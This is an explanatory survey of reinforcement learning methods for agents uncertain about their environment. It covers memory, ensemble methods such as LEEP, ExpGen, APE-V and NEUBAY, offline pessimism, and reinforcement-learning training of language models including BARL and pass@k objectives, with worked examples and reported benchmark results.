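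The benefit of memory depended on how far the test was from the training data. At 1.0, between the two training values, memoryless agents already matched agents trained on the test physics in two of the three bodies. At 2.0, outside the training range, they did worse than those agents in all three, so memory could help more. For the cheetah and quadruped, agents with memory even did slightly better than those trained on the test physics, although Jeen and colleagues suspect this was because the heavier bodies had produced less varied training data.

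With only two physical settings in training, an agent might have learned just to distinguish those two, much as the maze agent learned to distinguish its 128 mazes. One likely reason it still coped is that physics varies smoothly. A body twice as heavy as usual moves much like one 1.5 times as heavy, so actions that suit the lighter body are a reasonable start for the heavier one, whereas a route through one maze is of no use in another with different walls.

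The type of memory also mattered. An agent given its four most recent observations and actions, without a recurrent network, scored lower than an agent with no memory in five of the six settings. In a separate test, in which the walker's observations sometimes dropped out, Jeen and colleagues replaced the GRU with a transformer or with a structured state-space model, another design for long sequences. Both did worse than the GRU in every case, and training collapsed when they replaced it throughout the agent. The test was small in scale and gave each type of memory the same amount of internal storage, so it is weak evidence about much larger transformers.

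## Training methods that account for the unknown environment

No program can list every environment that fits its training data and work out how likely each one is. Practical methods instead train a small ensemble of networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. Four such methods, published between 2021 and 2026, use the ensemble differently. LEEP and ExpGen train by playing video games, while APE-V and NEUBAY learn from fixed records of earlier behaviour.

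### LEEP: four linked policies

LEEP, which Ghosh and colleagues published in 2021 along with the epistemic POMDP, trains four policies with PPO, each on its own set of levels representing one possible environment. It builds each set by drawing randomly from the training levels with replacement, so some levels appear several times and others never. With 200 draws from 200 levels, a set contains about 127 different levels.

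LEEP then merges the four policies into one. For each action, it takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives, then rescales these values to add up to 1. Suppose three policies go left at a junction with probability 0.95 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.95. The highest probability is 0.95 for both directions, so the merged policy picks each half the time. If all four go left with probability 0.95, the merged policy does too. The agent acts almost deterministically where its policies agree and randomly where they don't, which adding the same amount of noise everywhere can't achieve.

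Ghosh and colleagues chose this rule because it keeps any action to which at least one policy gives substantial probability. If the four policies were averaged instead, the agent would go left 72.5% of the time at the disputed junction. If the votes reflected the true chances, 75% for left and 25% for right, and the agent could keep trying until it got through, the ideal would be to follow the square-root rule and go left 63% of the time, which is between the results of the two merging methods.

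The four policies do not train separately. Each one maximises its own return minus a penalty for differing from the merged policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(πᵢ, π) = Σ πᵢ(a | s) ln( πᵢ(a | s) / π(a | s) ),

which is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose the first policy has memorised that a certain maze calls for a left turn at the start, and that this maze is missing from the other three sets. The other policies have no reason to turn left there, so the first pays a penalty for its confidence. It pays little or nothing for turning left because the cheese is visibly on the left, if the others have learned that too. The penalty therefore discourages tricks that work only on particular levels.

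A bound on the merged policy's return explains why agreement matters. Write Jᵢ(πᵢ) for the return of policy i in its own environment. If no reward is larger than r in size, the average return of the merged policy π over all n environments is at least

(1/n) Σ Jᵢ(πᵢ) − (√2 r / (1 − γ)²) × (average of √D(πᵢ, π)),

where the last average runs over the policies and the states they visit.

The proof compares π with πᵢ one decision at a time. Replacing πᵢ with π at a single state changes the outcome only to the extent that the two policies choose different actions. No action can be better or worse than π's usual choice by more than about r/(1 − γ). Summing these differences over an episode adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), and Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference in probabilities in terms of the square root of D.

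The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, every return lies between −10 and 10. If each πᵢ goes left 60% of the time and the merged policy does so 50% of the time, the penalty term is already about 20, as large as the whole range of possible returns. Ghosh and colleagues say they were not looking for the tightest bound.

They also prove that if the penalty has enough weight, the best joint solution gives the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments. If all four policies copied that one, the penalty would be zero, so the best joint solution must score at least as well, and the bound guarantees the merged policy at least that score. With four policies, γ = 0.9 and r = 1, a weight of about 35 is enough. The theorem motivates the method but doesn't cover the program they ran, which used a weight of 1, picked by trial on the Maze game, and left out the square root.

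### How well LEEP generalised

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than on training levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels, and LEEP's four policies together received as much play as a single PPO agent. LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the two scored about the same, but LEEP's results varied less between runs.

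When PPO trained on only 50 Maze levels, its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

Three comparisons on Maze help explain the gain. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so having several policies helps and linking them helps further. Averaging the policies gave lower scores than taking the highest probabilities. Distral, an earlier method that links policies in a similar way to learn several tasks faster, sped up training but did not improve scores on new levels.

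The merged policy still has no memory, so an agent that walks into a wall is just as likely to walk into it again on the next attempt.

LEEP did much worse when Zisselman and colleagues ran it on all 16 Procgen games in 2023. After 25 million steps, it scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and BigFish and lower on the other 13. Some of these differences were tiny, but LEEP scored 1.1 to PPO's 7.8 in Miner and 3.2 to PPO's 24.9 in StarPilot.

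LEEP also did badly on its training levels in those two games, scoring 1.9 against 11.3 in Miner and 5.3 against 29.0 in StarPilot, so it had failed to learn the games themselves and poor generalisation can't explain the results. One possible reason is that each of the four policies gets only a quarter of the experience. Another is that the merged policy acts at random wherever any of them disagree, which works poorly in games that need quick, exact moves. Training for 50 million steps helped in some games. LEEP then beat PPO in five of the ten games compared, including Dodgeball, but still scored only 0.8 in Miner.

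### ExpGen: exploring when the ensemble disagrees

When its policies disagree, LEEP in effect picks a direction at random. A person lost in a maze would do better to explore systematically and remember where they had been. ExpGen, a method developed by Zisselman and colleagues, explores in this way.

ExpGen trains ten memoryless networks to win the game, each with ordinary PPO and no penalty for differing from the others. It also trains one network with a recurrent memory to explore. The exploring network's reward for reaching new places is the logarithm of the distance between the current image, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and the second most similar image so far in the episode.

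An agent trained this way can't solve a maze by itself. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the agent from visiting new places, so it learns to visit everything except the goal. ExpGen needs the ten goal-seeking networks to reach the goal.

At test time, each of the ten networks proposes an action. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploring network for a short, random number of steps. The number is random because a fixed rule could create a new loop, in which the exploring network moves the agent one square right and the ensemble then moves it back.

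For each game, Zisselman and colleagues tuned the number of networks that must agree. It was six out of ten in Maze and eight in Heist. In five of the games it was one, so the ensemble always counts as agreeing and the exploring network is never used.

The table gives average scores on new levels after training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. IDAAC, a 2021 method, trains a network to ignore misleading details of the image. ExpGen can use either PPO or IDAAC to train its ten goal-seeking networks.

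| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen (PPO) | ExpGen (IDAAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |

ExpGen's score of 8.3 in Maze means that it solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous record holder. In Heist, ExpGen solved 74% of new levels, while PPO solved 24%, fewer than an agent acting at random. The gap between ExpGen and PPO was much smaller in training, at least in Maze, where ExpGen solved 96% of its training levels and PPO solved 91%.

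In a further test on Maze, Zisselman and colleagues kept the ensemble but replaced the exploring network with random actions. The score on new mazes fell from 8.2 to 6.2, a little below LEEP's 6.6. Of the 2.6 points that ExpGen gained over PPO, about 0.6 came from acting at random when the ensemble disagreed, and the other 2 from using the exploring network instead. Cutting the ensemble from ten networks to four lowered the score by only 0.2 points, so in Maze the way the agent explored when uncertain mattered far more than how finely the ensemble measured uncertainty.

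ExpGen does little for games in which the main difficulty is interpreting the image. In BigFish, the player's fish changes colour from level to level, and a network that has learned to ignore colour avoids mistakes caused by the change. IDAAC, which does nothing to help an agent recover from mistakes, scored 18.5 in BigFish, against 6.0 for ExpGen with PPO. PPG, a method that separates learning to act from learning to predict returns, led in several other games, including StarPilot and Leaper, and no method did well in Dodgeball. Using IDAAC inside ExpGen kept most of the advantages of both methods.

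Zisselman and colleagues report scores on Leaper of 4.0 for ExpGen and 4.4 for LEEP, although they write that ExpGen outperformed LEEP in every game. The difference means little because ExpGen's scores on Leaper varied so much between runs.

ExpGen uses memory only while it explores. The ten goal-seeking networks receive only the current image, so if enough of them misidentify the same wall as an opening, the agent will keep walking into it. Exploration can also be dangerous outside a game. Zisselman and colleagues suggest a second ensemble that estimates how much worse each action is than the usual choice, so that the agent could rule out actions that every member rates as harmful.

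### Learning from a fixed data set

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed record, can't test actions during training. The usual response is pessimism, also called conservatism, which assigns lower values to actions that the record doesn't cover well. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that a pessimistic agent gives up too much performance if it can see the results of its actions after training.

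One example is an agent that learns to drive across a city from recorded trips. Most trips use the main roads, and a few take a side street that looks quicker. An ordinary agent always takes the side street and may get stuck there. A pessimistic agent never takes it, because a few trips are weak evidence. An agent with memory can start down the side street and turn back if the traffic is bad.

Ghosh and colleagues use a corridor to show that turning back is hard for a memoryless agent. The agent starts in the middle, and the exit is n steps away at one end, with equal chances of left and right. An agent with memory walks to one end and, if there is no exit, walks back to the other. This takes n steps half the time and 3n steps otherwise, or 2n on average. A memoryless agent can't tell whether it is on the way out or on the way back, so it can't walk steadily in both directions past the same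 spot. It has to wander, and even the best random policy needs roughly n²/2 steps or more. When n = 100, that is about 5,000 steps, compared with 200 for the agent with memory. Randomness therefore makes up for very little of the missing memory in a long corridor, although it made up for much of it in the guessing game.

Pessimism doesn't solve this problem. A pessimistic memoryless policy may avoid doubtful actions, but if it still runs into trouble, it can't respond to what it has just seen.

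### APE-V: a belief over value functions

Ghosh and colleagues built a method called APE-V on this argument. An exact solution would need a probability for every possible environment, including its physics and rewards. APE-V instead keeps an ensemble of value functions, Q₁ to Qₙ, each estimating the future return of every action in one possible environment. It also keeps a belief, a list of weights b₁ to bₙ that start out equal and always add up to 1.

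The policy takes the current state and the belief as inputs, and it learns to choose actions with a high weighted value, Σ bₖ Qₖ. Training uses many randomly drawn beliefs, so that the policy learns how to act whichever member turns out to be right. The value functions also take the belief as an input, and their training accounts for how the belief will change after the next step. Their estimates can therefore include the benefit of an action that would resolve the uncertainty about which member is right.

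At test time the agent updates the weights after every step by checking which members predicted well. If it took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′, the error of member k is

eₖ = Qₖ(s, a) − (r + γ Qₖ(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the policy's next action. The program multiplies each weight by exp(−eₖ²) and rescales. The networks themselves do not change.

In the guessing game, for example, suppose there are two members with equal weights, one that assumes the garment is a coat and one that assumes it is a shirt, and take γ = 1. The agent guesses "coat", loses a point and sees the same picture again, and its next guess would be "shirt". The first member's value for "coat" was 0. Its new estimate is −2, one point for the wrong guess and another for guessing "shirt" next, which is also wrong if the garment is a coat. Its error is therefore 2, and the program multiplies its weight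 by exp(−4), or about 0.018. The second member's value for "coat" was already −1, for one wrong guess followed by "shirt", so its error is 0. The new weights are about 0.02 and 0.98, and "shirt" now has the higher weighted value. An exact calculation would have ruled out "coat" altogether, whereas APE-V leaves it a weight of about 2%, which is too small to affect the next guess.

### The locked-doors task

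Ghosh and colleagues tested APE-V in a room with four doors, three of them locked. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a small photograph of an aeroplane, a car, a ship or a truck, and the kind of vehicle indicates which door is open. The agent has 50 steps to get out. The task is the guessing game with walking added, so a memoryless agent can get stuck at one locked door.

APE-V had the highest success rate of the methods compared. Adding the changing weights only at test time, to an ensemble trained in the ordinary way, also helped a lot, but less than training the policy to expect them. APE-V could often get out even when only one of its five value functions was accurate for the photograph.

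The pessimistic agent did worse than a single network and often stood still without trying any door. Suppose one member values going right at 10 and going up at 0, a second reverses these values, and both value staying put at 4. Each move averages 5, but a pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for disagreement, here the standard deviation of 5, and gets 0. Staying put still scores 4 because the members agree on it, so the agent avoids the uncertain moves, including any that would get it out.

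APE-V also tended to try nearby doors first, even when they were not the most likely to be open. This can be the better plan when some doors take more steps to reach than others. Suppose a door 3 steps to the left has a 40% chance of being open, and one 12 steps to the right has a 60% chance. Going right first takes 12 steps, plus 15 more in 40% of cases, or 18 on average. Going left first takes 3 steps, plus 15 more in 60% of cases, or 12 on average.

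### APE-V on mazes and simulated robots

In a harder test, Ghosh and colleagues recorded moves from throughout a set of Procgen mazes and trained agents only on those recordings. The table shows the share of mazes the agents solved, averaged over four training runs.

| Method | 200 mazes: training | 200 mazes: new | 1,000 mazes: training | 1,000 mazes: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96% | 24% | 93% | 75% |
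| Pessimistic | 96% | 23% | 93% | 75% |
| APE-V | 97% | 31% | 92% | 79% |

APE-V beat the pessimistic agent by eight percentage points with 200 mazes, which is more than the variation between runs, and by four points with 1,000 mazes, which is about the same as that variation. Going from 200 to 1,000 mazes raised the pessimistic agent's success rate from 23% to 75%, so in this task more data helped much more than a better way of handling uncertainty. APE-V used only two value functions here, which limited how many possibilities it could distinguish.

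The gains were smaller still on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On the five data sets that Ghosh and colleagues highlight, APE-V beat SAC-N, the pessimistic method it builds on, in four and lost in one, with an average gain of about one point. The two methods performed about equally on recordings of random behaviour and on those that included expert behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues think that these recordings seldom leave several clearly different strategies plausible, so the agent has little to adapt between.

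RefPlan (Jeong et al., 2025) does more of its computation at test time. During an episode, a recurrent network turns recent experience into a belief about how the environment behaves. The agent uses a policy learned offline to propose many action sequences, then simulates them in models drawn from that belief. It combines the sequences into one plan, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its predicted return. Jeong and colleagues found that this improved several existing pessimistic policies on the standard benchmarks and performed well when data was scarce or the environment changed. A designer who already has a pessimistic policy can therefore add adaptation without starting again.

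### NEUBAY: training without pessimism

APE-V adapts, but it doesn't model the environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) follows the theory more closely. Its method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), learns an ensemble of world models, which are networks that predict the next state and reward. It then trains an agent with memory inside those models to maximise average return, with no penalty for uncertainty.

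The introductory example is a choice between two slot machines, or arms. The recordings contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays 1 point half the time. Nobody has pulled the second. At test time the agent has 100 pulls. If both arms' payout rates were known, the best policy would be to pull the better arm every time, which is deterministic and memoryless.

After training on the recordings, the models disagree about ten times as much about the second arm as about the first. A pessimistic agent subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from the predicted reward. If the multiple is large enough, the agent pulls the first arm 100 times, whatever the second is like. An agent trained without the penalty tries the second arm for a while and then settles on whichever arm seems better.

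Suppose ten pulls are enough to tell whether the second arm is better. If it gives a point 90% of the time, the agent that tries it earns about 90 points, compared with 50 for the pessimist. If it gives a point only 10% of the time, the agent earns 1 point from the ten trials and 45 from the rest, which is 4 fewer than the pessimist. The possible gain of 40 points is much larger than the possible loss because the agent can stop pulling a bad arm but keep pulling a good one. In their experiment, Ni and colleagues also found a small loss when the unseen arm was worse and a clear gain when it was better.

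The argument weakens if the recorded behaviour is already very good, because the unseen arm is then unlikely to be better and trying it is mostly a waste. It fails if one bad pull can do lasting damage. Ni and colleagues accept this and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

### Why NEUBAY looks so far ahead

Pessimism has been hard to give up partly because its penalties also limit overestimation. An agent that learns offline has to estimate the value of actions missing from its data, and some of its estimates will be too high by chance. Because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick overestimated ones. The errors then feed into its estimates for earlier states, and the agent gets no new experience to correct them.

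NEUBAY keeps it in check by simulating a long way ahead. If the agent simulates H steps and then relies on its own estimate for the rest, its target for learning is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ Q.

At γ = 0.99, an estimate Q that is 100 points too high would inflate the target by about 95 points when H = 5 and by about 8 points when H = 256.

Small errors build up over a long simulation because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. Earlier methods therefore usually stopped after a few steps. NEUBAY stops a simulation only when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network, limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Errors can then grow at most in proportion to the number of steps, whereas without it they could explode.

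The program draws one of its 100 models at the start of each simulation and uses it until the end, as in the definition of the epistemic POMDP. Earlier methods often drew a new model at every step. This would make the second slot machine good on one pull and bad on the next, so an agent couldn't learn to test it.

Looking far ahead was essential. In most tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the simulations ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues stopped each simulation as soon as disagreement exceeded the level found in 90% of the recorded data, the average score on the 12 D4RL tasks with walking and running robots dropped from 80.1 to 22.5. The agents that failed greatly overestimated their own returns.

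### Results on 33 data sets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on 33 data sets, in four groups. The first two, from D4RL and the NeoRL benchmark, involve simulated robots that run, hop or walk. The other two are Adroit, in which a robot hand manipulates objects, and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal.

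| Group | NEUBAY | Leading pessimistic method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and walking (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and walking (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the last column gives the best method that also uses a world model. NEUBAY trails in every group, but it set a new best average score on seven of the 33 data sets, though only three of these leads were statistically significant. It also beat APE-V on ten of the 11 data sets for which both have scores, for example by 106.4 to 90.3 on one of the walking tasks.

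The results follow a pattern that fits the slot-machine example but is not visible in the averages. Ni and colleagues sorted the data sets by the quality and variety of the recorded behaviour.

| Kind of data | Data sets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

When the recordings show poor behaviour, better untried actions probably exist, and an agent that explores can find some. Recordings of fairly good behaviour with little variety are harder for NEUBAY. The models are trained on only a narrow range of situations, so their predictions outside it may be wrong in ways that comparing 100 similar models doesn't reveal. On one hopping task with such recordings, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across the 12 D4RL tasks, a small penalty barely changed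 the average score, while a large one lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4.

To find out how much memory contributed, Ni and colleagues also trained a version of NEUBAY that uses only the current state. The Adroit and AntMaze rows leave out data sets on which the scores were zero.

| Group | With the whole history | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and walking (12) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL running and walking (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
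| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Memory made little difference in running and walking tasks, and on NeoRL the memoryless agent scored slightly higher. In AntMaze, the memoryless agent failed almost completely. This is roughly what we would expect if memory helps an agent try one route and then another. A running robot's current position and speed already contain most of the information it needs, if its physics match the recordings. But even with memory, NEUBAY scored far below the best pessimistic method in AntMaze, so memory alone did not make up for poor world models.

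All of these figures are somewhat inflated, because Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by running the finished agent in the real environment and keeping the best result. Other researchers in the field do the same, so the comparison is fair. But someone who had only a fixed record could not tune the settings this way, and NEUBAY is sensitive to both.

### Should offline agents be trained to adapt?

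In September 2026, Ni, Jain and colleagues generalised these ideas in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if an agent will keep learning or adjusting after training, offline training should produce what they call an adaptive policy prior, a starting policy that remembers what has happened, still tries uncertain actions and changes course when they fail. They apply this to agents that plan at test time or keep updating their networks, as well as to those that adapt only through memory.

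Part of their argument is that later learning may never recover a good action that training has all but ruled out. An agent that takes an action once in 10,000 attempts will rarely find out that it is good. Pessimistic training pushes the probabilities of many actions absent from the data towards zero, although the data never showed that these actions were bad.

Defenders of pessimism argue that value estimates for unrecorded actions are unreliable and that caution is safer. Ni and colleagues respond that long simulations can also control these errors, and that an adaptive agent can still be moderately cautious. The results for NEUBAY only partly support this response, because they show that an agent can learn without a penalty, but pessimistic methods still perform better on average in all four groups of tasks.

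Another view is that offline training should provide a stable start and leave adaptation to later learning. Ni and colleagues agree when further experience is plentiful, but argue that when it is scarce or expensive, an agent that starts with a very narrow range of behaviour may not have time to widen it. In the slot machine example, an agent with only 100 pulls has to be willing to try the second arm early.

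Ni and colleagues argue that offline methods that use the history or plan at test time still mostly recombine behaviour found in the recordings, and that their training does not encourage them to test an unfamiliar action and learn from the result. This is their reply to the last objection, that many offline methods already adapt.

Existing benchmarks can't settle the dispute because most test a finished policy under fixed conditions and don't measure whether it improves. Ni and colleagues propose scoring agents over several episodes in the same environment and letting them keep their memory between episodes. This would change which policy is best. An experiment that loses the agent 1 point but gains it 0.3 points in every later episode lowers its total score if only one episode counts, but raises it if at least four more follow.

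## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often improve them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with an answer key. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each response by comparing its reward with the average reward for all responses to the same problem.

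*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) argues that training language models by reinforcement learning has the same weakness as training an agent to label pictures. On a new problem, a model may need to try an approach, detect that it has failed and switch to another. Training on problems with a fixed answer key doesn't necessarily teach this.

### Memorised answers

If the answer to a training problem is 42, a model that immediately writes "42" earns the full reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the classical theorem to show that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and non-reflective, meaning that it never takes a wrong step and then reverses it. With discounting at γ = 0.999, a detour of 100 extra tokens reduces the value of a correct answer by about 10%.

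Without discounting, a response that makes a mistake and corrects it gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the answer, provided it fits within the length limit. Training could therefore produce a policy that does either.

To show that memorising answers can be enough to do well in training, the researchers ran GRPO with responses limited to 32 tokens, over several passes through the training problems. The model learned to skip its reasoning and write only the final answer. Its training accuracy eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did much worse on new problems. This confirms that we can't tell from training reward alone whether a model reasons or has memorised the answers. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training leads to memorising, because 32 tokens leave almost no room for anything else.

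### The claimed exponential gap

A second theorem in *Beyond Markovian* states that a policy that updates its beliefs can do exponentially better at test time than the best memoryless one. The proof uses a tree with T levels of left-or-right choices and 2ᵀ end points. One end point gives a reward of 1, and the agent doesn't know which. After reaching a wrong one, it can return to the top and try again. An agent with memory rules out each wrong end point it reaches, so it always finds the reward eventually. According to the proof, every memoryless policy has an expected return of 1/2ᵀ.

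That figure is right for a deterministic memoryless policy, which reaches the same end point on every pass, but not for a randomised one. The proof relies on the agent's chances of ever reaching each end point adding up to 1, which is true only for a single pass. An agent that turns left or right at random can reach a different end point each time, so with no time limit it is certain to find the reward.

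With a limit of m passes and N end points, where m is at most N, the agent with memory succeeds with probability m/N and the random one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵐ. For ten levels, N is 1,024:

| Passes allowed | Deterministic, memoryless | Random, memoryless | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 0.1% | 39% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

Compared with random choice alone, memory improves the chance of success by a factor of at most about 1.58, however deep the tree. The exponential gap is therefore between deterministic memoryless policies and those that use memory or random choice, and random choice is enough to remove most of it.

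A similar theorem in *ECHO* (2026), for agents that act over several turns, does give an exponential gap. For any number of turns d, there is a task in which an agent that uses the evidence it receives always succeeds, while one that ignores it succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d). At 11 turns that is about one in 1,000, the same as the chance of guessing ten binary digits. Choosing at random doesn't help here because the agent has no time to start again.

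### The text so far is already a memory

A language model chooses each token based on the problem and everything it has written so far, so within a single response it is not memoryless in the way these theorems require. If it has tried x = 3 and failed, that attempt is in the text, and a fixed rule that reads the text can try x = 4 next. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) notes that generating text this way satisfies the Markov property, with a state that grows by one token at each step.

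Zhang, Wang and colleagues observe that the text leaves out past rewards, which a full history would include. But they treat the text as the history in their method, because it contains all the earlier steps and the model receives no rewards at test time.

Models may lack an incentive to use this memory. Even ordinary training provides one while a problem is still difficult. Suppose a model's first approach works half the time, it can tell when that approach has failed, and its second approach then works half the time. Checking and switching raises its success rate from 50% to 75%, so training should favour it. The incentive fades as the model learns which approach works on each training problem.

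Reflection can become more common under ordinary training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a model before and after GRPO on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The trained model used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3. But the word doesn't guarantee a useful check, and inserting such words into the original model's text by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of training.

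A long record of past actions can even worsen a model's performance. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained models on logic puzzles, giving them either the full sequence of earlier actions or just the current position. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 76.1% of Sokoban puzzles with only the position, compared with 2.5% with the action sequence. On Sudoku the figures were 97.1% and 92.3%. The position contains all the information needed to choose the next move, and a model given only past actions had to work out the position from them.

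### BARL: candidate answers as possible environments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed a training method, BARL, to supply the missing incentive. For each training problem, the model writes five responses. Each response's final answer, along with the true answer, defines a possible environment in which that answer is correct.

The program divides a response into steps of 128 tokens. In the environment for answer i, the reward for a step is the rise in the model's probability of giving answer i if it had to stop there. BARL then values a step at

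Σ Qᵢ × bᵢ × exp(−β × total mismatch for i),

after rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Qᵢ is the expected return if answer i is correct, and bᵢ is the model's current probability of giving that answer. The mismatch is the difference between the reward predicted by environment i and the reward the program actually observed, added up over earlier steps. The observed reward comes from the answer key, and β was 1 in the maths experiments.

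Suppose the true answer is 12 and another candidate is 15. A step of reasoning raises the model's probability for 15 from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers its probability for 12 from 0.6 to 0.3. If 15 were correct, the reward would have been +0.3, but the observed reward is −0.3. Because the two rewards differ by 0.6, the weight of 15 is multiplied by exp(−0.6), about 0.55. After rescaling, 15 has a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.7. The model still gets some credit for pursuing a plausible wrong answer, but the credit shrinks as evidence against that answer accumulates.

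These weights are available only during training because they require the correct answers. At test time, unlike an APE-V agent, the model has to infer from its own text when to switch.

The researchers had first tried to measure uncertainty with an ensemble of value functions, as APE-V does. This failed, probably because the value functions shared most of their parameters. Fully separate networks might have worked but would have required a lot of compute.

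### A three-token task and maths problems

The first test of BARL was a small artificial task. The agent writes a string of up to 29 tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward when it writes the prompt token three times in a row. The prompt is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in testing. A string of 29 tokens is just long enough to contain all 27 possible triplets.

Ordinary training produced a policy that memorised the training solutions and failed on the new prompt. For example, a policy that always begins 000111 solves every training episode but never solves the test if it keeps repeating those six tokens. Tokens drawn uniformly at random would include 222 about 52% of the time. BARL generalised well, and did so even better when its only candidates were 000, 111 and 222.

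Both methods trained the same kind of network, so extra memory did not cause the difference. BARL's training signal rewarded any candidate triplet that the agent had not yet tried in the episode, so it rewarded 222 even though 222 was never the right answer during training. The task shows the value of a good list of possibilities, but only BARL was given that list.

On maths, BARL had to take its candidates from the model's own responses. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of test problems, with one answer per problem. The progress-reward baseline also rewards steps that make the true answer more likely, but it doesn't consider other candidates.

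| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

On the smallest model, BARL scored 1.9 points higher than GRPO. Of those points, 1.2 came with the progress reward, which leaves 0.7 for the weighting of candidate answers. The averages varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points between training runs, so the 0.7-point gain is small and far from exponential.

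BARL reduced response length more than it improved accuracy. When the researchers allowed up to six attempts per problem, it needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO and up to 39% fewer than the progress-reward baseline. The original 1.5B model reflected more often than the BARL model but solved far fewer problems, so how often a model reflects is a poor measure of whether it explores well.

### Scoring the best of several attempts

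Developers often let a model write k separate responses and count a problem as solved if at least one is correct. They call this score pass@k. Each response starts from the problem alone, so here the model really does have no memory of its failures. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that always writes the same response gains nothing from extra attempts. Suppose a problem has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct, and the model has two attempts.

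| How the model chooses | First attempt correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest answer twice | 70% | 70% |
| Independent draws with the best odds for two attempts (78/22/0) | 59% | 74% |
| The likeliest answer, then the next | 70% | 90% |

The independent draws do better than repetition over two attempts but worse on the first. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that most policy-gradient methods train for a single attempt, even when developers later score the best of several. Some newer methods train for pass@k directly. One way is to credit each response only with how much it raises the best score in its group, so two correct responses to the same problem earn nothing extra.

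Training for pass@k can also lower pass@1 by shifting emphasis towards harder problems. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) traces this to the weight each problem receives, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. At k = 8, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a weight of about 7.5, and one that it solves half the time has a weight of about 0.06. Because the model uses the same network for all problems, changes that help with the hard ones can make it worse at the easier ones.

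*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) trains five small add-ons to one model and takes one response from each, instead of drawing five independent responses from one policy. If a model spreads its probability over five kinds of solution, five independent responses include all five kinds at most 3.84% of the time. On Sudoku, the five add-ons raised pass@5 from 74.2% to 80.3%, while a single add-on five times as large stayed at 74.2%. 44% of the puzzles were solved by exactly one of the five add-ons, and only 6% by all five. The add-ons have no memory of one another's failures and work like a policy that knows only the step number.

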